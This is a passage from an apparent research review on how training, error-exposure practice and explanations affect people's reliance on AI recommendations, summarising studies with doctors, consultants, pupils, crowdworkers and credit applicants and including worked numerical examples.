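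In response to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. The trial can't settle this, since no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The experiment in Sánchez's review supports their argument, because wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. If they are right, doctors may need practice in checking any advice against the evidence more than they need facts about language models. The danger from chatbots would be no smaller, though, because a doctor can consult a chatbot on every case but a colleague on only some.

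### Access to the model, not training

An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. Sixty physicians in Pakistan took training on AI, including language models. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time.

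The researchers trained both groups, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of having the model, although the abstract concludes that the result underscores the need for AI education. Their later trial of confidence signals also used only trained doctors, so none of their three trials measures the effect of training.

The model alone scored 11.5 points (5.5 to 17.5) higher than the trained doctors who could use it. Perhaps they rejected some of its good advice or didn't consult it enough. In the trial with planted errors, doctors lost points because they accepted bad advice. Both results would make sense if the doctors, like Anna in the earlier example, were poor at telling good advice from bad.

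The planted errors lowered doctors' scores compared with sound advice, but not necessarily compared with no advice. Doctors who received flawed recommendations in half of their cases scored 73.3%, while doctors without a model in the earlier trial scored 42.6%. The two trials may have used different cases, so the difference between these scores is not a reliable measure of the advice's effect.

### Less trust, better discrimination and better decisions

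A course can lower users' trust, improve their discrimination between right and wrong recommendations, or improve their decisions, and it may do one of these without the others. In the invented example below, staff receive 100 yes/no recommendations, of which 80 are right. The table shows how they respond before training and after each of three different courses.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Correct final answers |
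|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 20 points | 78 |
| Course that makes staff doubt everything | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 20 points | 72 |
| Course that helps staff recognise errors | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 50 points | 84 |
| Course that makes staff reject anything odd | 60 (75%) | 4 (20%) | 55 points | 76 |

Staff accept less advice after each of the three courses, so a questionnaire might show a fall in trust, but only one course improves their decisions. Staff who learn to reject anything odd are best at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they make more mistakes than before because they reject 12 more right recommendations and catch only 10 more wrong ones.

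The course still reduces total harm if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A hospital might accept that trade-off for a drug that can kill, but a company sorting customer emails probably would not.

### Lessons tested against no lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high-school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this over-reliance, but students who had read it ignored more of the right recommendations, according to a summary of the trial.

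For these students, the lesson increased under-reliance without clearly preventing errors. A text may be too weak an intervention. A student can learn from it that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong at maths, but to recognise a particular wrong answer she has to be able to solve the puzzle or at least test the solution.

In a 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a "prompt engineering overview". The overview used videos and documents to explain and illustrate effective ways to use the tool.

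About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material. The figures in the spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

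| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on tasks that suited GPT-4 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct answers on the brand problem | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent on the brand problem | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the brand recommendation (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with the overview did slightly better work than those who had GPT-4 alone (p = 0.014). On the brand problem, they were right less often, by 10.6 points. That difference is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.082) and is compatible with anything from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about one. Both groups with GPT-4 clearly did worse on this problem than consultants without it.

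Perhaps the overview made consultants more willing to let GPT-4 solve the problem, and they spent less time on the interviews. They finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 without the overview, but the experiment doesn't show what they skipped. The experiment also included only one problem that GPT-4 got wrong. A newer model might solve that problem, though it would presumably fail on others.

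Managers may find such errors hard to catch afterwards. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated GPT-4 users' recommendations as more coherent than those of consultants without AI, even among consultants who got the problem wrong. A firm that judged the overview by how polished the reports looked would have concluded that it worked.

Staff courses often teach people both how to get more out of a tool and how to catch its errors. Employers should test these skills separately, because someone can get better at using a chatbot without getting better at noticing its errors.

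### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, observe that literacy lessons often rely on static materials. They include in this group the interventions that Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied in people without technical training. Fan's team built a more active lesson of about 15 minutes. Users play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, answer questions by imitating examples, and choose which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. The lesson also shows how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals.

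The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, give money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel. They knew they would not spend any real money.

Self-rated AI literacy was higher after the tutorial than after the video (55.2 versus 51.4 out of 70). Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale with the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 with the video, and the two falls did not differ significantly. Fan and colleagues think this may be because both lessons discussed the limitations of AI. If they had measured only the tutorial group, they could have attributed the whole fall to the role-play.

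The tutorial also reduced the odds that the chatbot would persuade people by 42% (p = 0.045). The reduction in the number of people persuaded would be smaller than 42%. For example, if the chatbot had persuaded half of those who watched the video, it would have persuaded about 37% of those who took the tutorial (confidence interval 26% to 49%).

The chatbot was less successful in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether honest or manipulative. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial pledged more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($72 versus $63), and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). But these amounts are hypothetical, and they leave out everyone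 who refused.

The experiment measured compliance with requests, not how often people accepted right and wrong advice, so we can't calculate discrimination from it. It also can't show whether people made better decisions, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should give to a particular charity.

### A workshop on questioning the answer

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a workshop that gave more time to practice. In two hours, French pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

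Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, which in most cases ran GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and the other three left some of it out, so the answer was likely to be vague or incomplete. Nobody told the pupils about this difference. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and they could ask follow-up questions before answering in their own words.

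| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils from the workshop were more likely to try to fix a poor start, and they judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their average score was about one point higher (p = 0.040), but both groups got only a little over half of the available marks.

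The evidence that the workshop made participants better at telling prompts apart is weaker. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22.9 points with the workshop and 12.5 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly on d′, a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made participants more likely to act on the problems they noticed.

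The pupils' own prompts show why the last step, a correct override, matters. When pupils who had not taken the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, they scored about four points lower on those problems than when they accepted it, presumably because they left out something important. Pupils who had taken the workshop showed no such drop. Telling people to question a machine can therefore do harm if they don't know what to replace its suggestion with.

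The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the study was not randomised. The researchers also had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science, and a difference of one point could easily have existed before the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The main analysis treats pupils as independent, even though whole classes took part together and classmates share teachers and lessons, so the p-values are probably too small.

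The workshop is promising mainly because follow-up questions increased so much. However, the researchers recorded only whether pupils asked one, and they didn't test whether the habit lasted longer than two days.

### Self-rated literacy and trust

Surveys of AI literacy are much cheaper than experiments, but they show correlations, not what would happen if an employer sent its staff on a course. Haritz and colleagues summarise earlier work as finding that more literate people tend to trust a system less when they can't see how it works, while people who see more practical value in AI tend to rely on it more. But people who already distrust AI may read more about its failures, and those who use it at work may come to know more about it and also find it more useful.

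Self-rated literacy has also predicted behaviour poorly. In the classroom study, Clerc and colleagues found essentially no correlation (r = 0.01) between pupils' answers to a questionnaire on generative AI and their final scores. The questionnaire did not predict how pupils handled the prompts either, though nobody had validated it for that age group.

Fan and colleagues found a similar gap among adults. The tutorial raised self-rated literacy and reduced persuasion, but people with higher literacy scores were not significantly less likely to be persuaded by the chatbot, and neither literacy nor trust explained the tutorial's effect. If an employer asks staff at the end of a course how well they understand AI, their ratings will probably be higher than before, whether or not anyone has become better at catching wrong answers.

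## Training users on the system's own errors

Error-exposure training aims to show users what their own system's mistakes look like, since a course on AI can leave them knowing only that systems make mistakes. Users practise with the system they will use at work, on old cases for which the organisation knows the right answers. They form a rule for when to doubt the system from the errors they see.

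Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose four steps for each practice case:

1. The user handles the case as she would at work, and may leave it to the system.
2. She learns the right answer, the system's answer and whether she should have relied on it.
3. She sees two related cases, one to which the lesson still applies and one to which it no longer does.
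4. She writes down a rule that says which cases are affected and what to do with them.

Suppose a benefits system wrongly recommends rejecting a self-employed plumber after one unusually good month. From this case alone, an officer might conclude that the system misjudges plumbers, or income in general. She then sees that it made the same mistake with a self-employed childminder but correctly handled an employee who had received a bonus. Now she can write a more useful rule: "If the applicant is self-employed, check the whole year's income." A written description of the system's failures would give her the same rule, but no practice in recognising the cases it covers.

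### Choosing the practice cases

Trainers have to pick errors deliberately, because a random sample contains too few. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, 20 random cases contain two errors on average, and about one sample in eight contains none. If one kind of failure occurs in 2% of cases, a user would need about 150 random cases to see it three times. But if half of the practice cases are errors, users may think the system is wrong half the time, so the trainer should also tell them the real rate.

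Showing users different kinds of failure matters more than showing them many errors. Mozannar's team simulated learners that classified images and remembered every lesson perfectly. Four well-chosen examples raised their accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, and ten more added only 0.2 points. People need more repetition, but a few examples can still help them. In a 2018 experiment by Chandrasekaran and others, cited by Mozannar's team, seven handpicked examples made people better at detecting the failures of a system that answered questions about pictures.

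A separate simulation, in which artificial learners answered questions about text passages, suggests that trainers mainly need to know where users err on their own. When the software that chose the examples had full information, the learners' accuracy after 30 examples was 6.4 points below the best possible result. The gap was 6.9 points if the software didn't know when the learners were already inclined to rely on the AI, but 13.5 points if it didn't know where they tended to err themselves. An organisation should therefore test staff without the system before it designs the training, so that practice time doesn't go to system errors that everyone would notice anyway.

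The order of the cases may matter too, since a run of correct outputs at the start, as in the mammography experiment, can make users less vigilant. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they experienced. Bad experiences with the aid had stronger effects than good ones. This is a reason to include errors early, though it doesn't show which order works best.

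### Missed alarms and wrong advice

Most of the early research on this kind of training used simulated control rooms and cockpits with automated aids. An operator makes an omission error when she misses a fault because the aid raised no alarm, and a commission error when the aid raises an alarm but recommends the wrong action and she follows it.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms relied less complacently on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they made as many commission errors as the others.

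The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. But the result makes sense, because seeing the aid miss a fault taught people nothing about how accurate its diagnoses were. An organisation that wants staff to catch both missed faults and wrong diagnoses should therefore include both in the practice cases.

*Automation bias and errors* (2000) tested training on automation bias itself and compared two-person crews with people working alone. Teaching people about the bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't report.

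In a related experiment with students, training about automation bias reduced omission errors, so there is no reliable split in which experience prevents omission errors and instruction prevents commission errors.

Taking the aid away would not solve the problem either. *Automation*, an experiment that compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid, found that omission errors came from having the aid, not from general complacency. But people with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly.

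A later review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts are affected as well as novices. The experiments are compatible with this, since training reduced some errors but did not eliminate the problem. A hospital or control room that needs to stop nearly every error can't rely on training alone.

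### A tutorial without any errors

Training can also teach users the patterns a model has found, in the hope that they will do the task better themselves. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Their model, a simple text classifier, was right 86% of the time. One pattern it had found was that fake reviews often mention "Chicago", perhaps because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of specific places in it.

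The researchers randomly assigned 480 crowdworkers to one of five tutorials or to no training. Some tutorials consisted of written guidelines, some of ten example reviews, and one of both. For each example, participants gave an answer and then saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the words that had influenced the model's answer. All participants then judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was about 60% after the tutorials. Every tutorial group was more accurate than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples.

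Lai's team also tried choosing examples so that important words came up again after a gap, because spaced repetition helps people remember what they learn. They expected this to work better than picking examples at random, but it was no more effective. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the training worked. About 90% of those who got the guidelines together with the spaced examples found their tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but they did not judge reviews significantly better than people with no training.

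Interviews with 16 students who tried the tutorials help explain the small gains. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the model treated certain words as signs of a fake. Someone who has memorised that "Chicago" means "fake" will make mistakes when she reads reviews of New York hotels. She might avoid them if she knew the likely reason for the pattern.

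The tutorial also could not teach users when to doubt the model, because the model happened to be right on all ten examples. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the model and recommend showing its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

In a second experiment, everyone took a tutorial. Some participants also saw highlighted words while they judged the new reviews, with one colour for signs of a genuine review and another for signs of a fake. Their accuracy rose to about 70%. Some groups were also shown the model's answers, but only 26 of 320 participants did better than the model, and most would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

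### Learning where a model fails

Mozannar's team tested their four-step method on 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They simulated an AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or politics, and always wrong on others, so that they would know exactly what participants should learn. One group practised with nine examples chosen by the new method. A second practised with examples chosen by an existing method and did not see the related cases. The third group had no training.

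All participants then answered 15 questions, either themselves or by pressing a button to let the AI answer. The trained groups could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so they had to rely on what they had learned. The untrained group had the advantage of seeing it first. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

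| | Four-step training | No training, but AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The trained group did better on the questions they answered themselves but worse on those they delegated to the AI, so the overall scores were almost the same. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who delegated at random would score about 47% on the delegated questions. The trained group did only slightly better.

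In their written rules, only 25 of the 50 people in this group correctly identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The people with correct rules scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused the difference, since people who write good rules may also be more careful readers. Even the participants with correct rules often let the AI answer on topics where it was wrong, although their own rules were on the screen.

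A trainer can read the rules that trainees have written about the system's errors before they start work. If an officer has written "The system is bad with people" after a lesson about self-employed applicants, two more examples may correct her overly broad rule.

### Finding the lessons automatically

For a real model, nobody knows in advance what the right lessons are. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software to find and describe them. In their main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos taken from cars, with help from an older object-detection model. The method works as follows:

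1. **Collect answers.** Some people do the task alone and with the AI, so that the researchers learn where people err and when they choose to use it.
2. **Group similar cases.** Software turns each photo into a list of numbers, such that similar photos get similar lists. It then searches for groups of neighbouring photos in which people would make fewer mistakes if they always used the AI, or always ignored it.
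3. **Describe each group.** A language model summarises captions from inside the group and contrasts them with captions from outside. The software looks for photos that don't fit the summary, and the language model revises it.
4. **Teach the groups.** Users practise on a photo from each group, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then see the description, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and AI in that group, and more photos from it. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

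In the second step, the software scores each possible group by its gain, which is the number of mistakes people make with their current habits minus the number they would make by following the recommendation. For instance, if people make 15 mistakes on 50 photos of motorways at night, and would make 6 by always using the AI, the gain is 9. The group must also be neither too small nor too large, and the same action must be right for most of its photos. Otherwise the rule would apply too rarely to matter, or would be wrong too often to follow.

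The third step matters because a first summary often leaves out what distinguishes a group. In one example, the language model initially described a group as photos of motorways at night. The software then found a similar photo of a busy city street that was outside the group. After two revisions, the description specified an uncongested motorway. The captions had not made this detail obvious because they rarely mentioned the absence of cars.

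About 50 people in each arm of the experiment judged 20 photos per condition. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 78.5% |
| AI without practice | 77.2% |
| AI after practice with feedback only | 80.4% |
| AI after full training | 82.6% |
| AI after full training, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% |
| AI with recommendations on screen but no practice | 81.4% |

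Full training improved accuracy by 5.4 points over using the AI without practice (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Trained participants were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photo instead of 7.8. This is some of the best evidence for error-exposure training, because the model and its errors were real and the trained group did better than people alone or the AI alone.

It is less clear that the descriptions were responsible. People who practised with feedback but saw no descriptions scored only 2.2 points lower than those with full training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The feedback-only group also practised on groups that another algorithm had chosen. Mozannar and colleagues note that this simpler practice did not significantly improve accuracy over no practice, but that doesn't show that full training was better than simple practice.

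The rate at which participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer rose from 16.5% to 25.5% with full training. The researchers did not report this rate separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't calculate how well participants discriminated between them.

The same method made no difference in a second experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice knowledge questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They scored 75.0% without training and 74.4% with it. Without the AI they scored 52.8%, so they had much to gain from following it and fewer chances to correct it. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer, and these explanations often expressed uncertainty. Training may add little when users can already see signs of uncertainty in the output.

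Showing the recommendations beside the questions without any practice lowered the score to 69.8%, although the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Cabrera's woodpecker warnings also appeared beside the case and helped, but the researchers had simulated the AI and knew exactly where it failed. Software that finds a model's weak spots can be wrong about them, so an organisation should check the software's recommendations on new cases before showing them to staff.

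### Correcting people's view of their own ability

To decide whether to follow advice, users also have to judge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct this judgement. The 249 participants answered each logic question before and after seeing an AI's advice. They completed six questions, then four practice questions, then six more, and estimated after each set of six how many they had got right. The advice was wrong on two questions in each set and on two of the practice questions.

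About half of the participants saw the correct answers to the practice questions after responding. If they had chosen a wrong answer, they also read why it was wrong and why the correct one was right. The others answered the same questions without feedback. Among people who had misjudged their scores and then received feedback, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions out of six before the tutorial to 1.14 afterwards.

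The effect on reliance seemed to depend on how people had misjudged themselves. The table shows results before and after the tutorial.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 46% before, 51% after | 73% before, 55% after |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 24% before, 36% after | 68% before, 45% after |
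| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice (RSR) | 29% before, 52% after | 72% before, 30% after |

The researchers set a strict significance threshold because they were testing several hypotheses. The improvements among people who had overrated themselves did not meet it, but the declines among people who had underrated themselves did. According to He and colleagues, the tutorial may have shown those who had underrated themselves that they were better than they had thought, but also given them the illusion that they were better than the AI.

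A simpler explanation is that luck evened out. Suppose someone usually gets about four questions out of six right. If she estimates that she got four but happens to get six, the researchers count her as underrating herself. In the next set she will probably get about four, so her score will fall even if the tutorial did nothing. In the same way, scores would rise among people who were counted as overrating themselves because they were unlucky in the first set. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%.

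Separating the tutorial's effect from luck would require comparing these people with others who misjudged themselves in the same way but got no feedback. The researchers found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance when they compared everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who did not. They think benefits for one group and harm to the other cancelled out, but the result is also consistent with the tutorial having little effect on either group.

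The possible harm is still worth guarding against. A trainer who tells an officer that she did better than she expected should also tell her how the system did on the same cases. If she got 14 of 20 right and the system got 18, she has reason to be more confident in herself but not to overrule the system more often.

### When one failure discredits everything

A dramatic error can lead users to distrust the whole system when they should distrust it only in certain cases. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. In Dzindolet's research, students looking for camouflaged soldiers came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing unexplained errors.

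An invented example shows the loss of accuracy. A system is right in 90 of 100 yes/no cases, but in only three of the eight that involve self-employed applicants. An officer working alone is right in 75% of cases, whether or not the applicant is self-employed.

| What she does after the training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Follows the system every time | 90 |
| Decides the eight self-employed cases herself | 87 + 6 = 93 |
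| Decides every case herself | 75 |

An officer who learns the right lesson gets three more answers right, but one who comes to distrust the system generally and stops using it gets 15 fewer right. The training is therefore worthwhile on average only if more than five officers learn the right lesson for each one who stops using the system.

This reaction doesn't appear to be common in the experiments on training. In the traffic-light study, people used the AI's answers more after training. In the study by He's team, agreement with the AI hardly changed after the tutorial, even though half of the practice advice was wrong. In both experiments, participants saw a mix of right and wrong outputs, which may have kept any single error from having too much influence. Trainers can provide the same mix by following each error with a similar case that the system got right.

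### When the system changes or users forget

Training on a system's errors applies only to the version that made them. Suppose staff are right in 80% of self-employed cases and the system in only 40%, so staff have learned to decide these cases themselves and follow the system on the rest. An update then makes the system right in 95% of self-employed cases but only 50% of cases involving seasonal workers, where staff would also be right 80% of the time. If staff keep doing what they learned, they will make 15 more errors per 100 self-employed cases than if they followed the system, and 30 more per 100 seasonal cases than if they decided for themselves.

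Before introducing a new version, an organisation can run the old practice cases through it. If the errors have disappeared, the organisation needs to tell staff that the rule no longer applies. But those cases can't reveal new weaknesses, so it also has to test the new version on a wider set of recent cases. Using the method from Mozannar's team, it could reuse the answers people gave without the AI and would mainly need the new version's outputs.

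What users learn about a system's errors can also become outdated if the system stays the same but the cases change, for instance when a new industry opens in the area. He and colleagues mention an experiment by Chiang in which a brief lesson explained that a model may perform differently on different data. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model in cases unlike those it had learned from.

There is little evidence on how long the effects of error-exposure training last. In the experiments by Lai, Mozannar and He, participants took the test right after training. Even with no delay, all four of the students interviewed by Lai's team who had received only the guidelines felt that there were too many to remember, and participants asked to be able to look them up during the task.

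Until someone tests how much staff forget over months, it is sensible to train them shortly before they start using a system, limit the training to a few rules and keep those rules easy to look up. An organisation can measure forgetting among its own staff by testing them on past cases they haven't seen, of the same kinds used in training. If an officer catches 14 of 20 errors in the first week and only eight two months later, she needs another practice session. Each test should also include some correct outputs, because otherwise she could catch all 20 errors by rejecting everything.

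## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

A benefits officer can learn where a system goes wrong by seeing hundreds of cases, but a claimant usually sees only the decision in her own case. Because the office has already decided, she chooses whether to accept or contest the decision, rather than whether to follow advice. Her trust is well placed if she accepts sound decisions and contests unsound ones. The same holds for a loan applicant who can complain to the lender, or a patient who can ask for a second opinion.

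For people affected by decisions, discrimination is the share of unsound decisions they contest minus the share of sound ones they contest. If claimants contest 30% of unsound refusals and 10% of sound ones, discrimination is 20 percentage points. Mistakes in either direction do harm. A claimant who does not contest an unsound refusal may be unable to pay her rent, and one who appeals against a sound refusal loses weeks and takes up time officers could spend on other appeals.

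Claimants know some things that officers don't, so a claimant can see at once that the office has recorded the wrong income for her. But like an officer with a single file, she can't tell whether the model gives savings too much weight. She also has little reason to contest an error in her favour, such as approval for a loan she can't afford, so complaints reveal only some of a system's mistakes.

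### Trust after a disappointing result

Most experiments on explanations for affected people have measured how much they trust the decision or how fair they find it. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners on an online course who had graded their own essays and received grades from classmates. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades and corrected them for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Each learner received the final grade with one of three messages, chosen at random:

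- **Low transparency:** a sentence saying that the grade came from classmates.
- **Medium transparency:** a short description of the statistical procedure, which said that it adjusts for easy and harsh graders.
- **High transparency:** the same description, along with the classmates' original grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the grade they had given themselves.

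| Average trust score | Disappointed learners | Other learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

The gaps at low and high transparency are both about one standard deviation, and the three gaps differed significantly (p = 0.035). Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restores trust after a disappointing grade, and that adding detail about the outcome removes this benefit. The extra detail may have confused people, since those who saw it reported understanding the grading less well than those who saw the medium message.

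However, the groups were small, and about two fifths of the change in the gap from low to medium transparency came from lower trust among learners who were not disappointed. Kizilcec doesn't report a direct test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72.

The experiment did not check whether the grades were right. In an earlier study that Kizilcec cites, only 66% of the median grades from classmates were within 10% of an instructor's grade. The algorithm was more accurate than a simple average, but some disappointed learners probably still had good reason to complain. The medium message reassured them without telling them anything about their own essays. The high-transparency message showed, for example, whether one classmate had given a far lower grade than the others. If that lowered a learner's trust in a wrong grade, her trust became better calibrated, although the drop would count as a loss in this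 study.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of transparency in public decisions: access to the algorithm and an explanation of its result. The scenarios were a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the increase extended to the official who made the decision. The effects differed between the scenarios, so what works for visas may not apply to fraud investigations.

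Fang, Zhou and Chen repeated the study in China in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (2025). According to FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replication studies, they confirmed that explanations increase trust but found that access mattered too. Both studies concern how trustworthy a decision seems. An explanation that makes a mistaken suspicion of fraud seem more trustworthy harms the person suspected if it stops her from objecting.

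### The same recommendations with different reasons

People also judge fairness by the factors an explanation mentions, and these can be a poor guide. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 laypeople to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. The participants made the decisions, as a recruiter would, but their fairness judgements are also relevant to the people being judged.

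Everyone saw the same 14 recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The six errors followed gender stereotypes, with three women professors misclassified as teachers and three men teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw highlighted words from one of two simple models, which agreed on all 14 biographies. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The highlighting accurately reflected each model, so participants weren't misled by false reasons, unlike the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment.

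| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | – | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The fairness ratings differed by one point even though the two models made the same mistakes. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of the system's recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two groups with explanations.

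These overrides did not make decisions more accurate. Differences in accuracy between the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.260), and someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time. Participants who saw gendered words overruled more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations.

The explanations did change who suffered from the errors. Without explanations, participants wrongly classed 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Explanations featuring gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 points, whereas those featuring job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed because participants became more likely to class women as professors and men as teachers, whatever their real jobs. An employer might welcome the more equal error rates, but an individual applicant was no more likely to get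 a correct decision.

All the system's errors in the experiment followed stereotypes by design, so overruling stereotyped recommendations was an effective way to reduce the gap. With a different mix of errors, the same behaviour could widen it. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that a model can be unfair without using gender, and that using gender can sometimes make a model fairer. A rejected applicant who reads only job-related reasons therefore can't tell whether the system treats women and men equally. That requires comparing error rates across many applicants, which a regulator can do but an individual applicant can't.

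### Recognising a wrong credit decision

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, ran an online experiment to test whether explanations help consumers recognise wrong decisions on credit card applications (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025). The FCA's annex gives a planned sample of 8,860 people, enough to detect a difference of five percentage points between groups. Each participant judged five decisions: a correct acceptance, a correct rejection, and three errors. The algorithm had wrong data in one error, relied too much on one fact in another, and ignored a relevant fact in the third.

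The four groups received different versions of the lender's message:

- **Data available:** six facts about the applicant, such as income and late payments, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. The message warned that the algorithm did not always consider all of them.
- **Factors used:** only the facts the algorithm had considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt the application.
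- **Both:** the factors used, with averages and sources.
- **Both and the rule:** the same table and the rule that produced the decision, for instance that the lender accepts anyone with no recent debt collection accounts or late payments.

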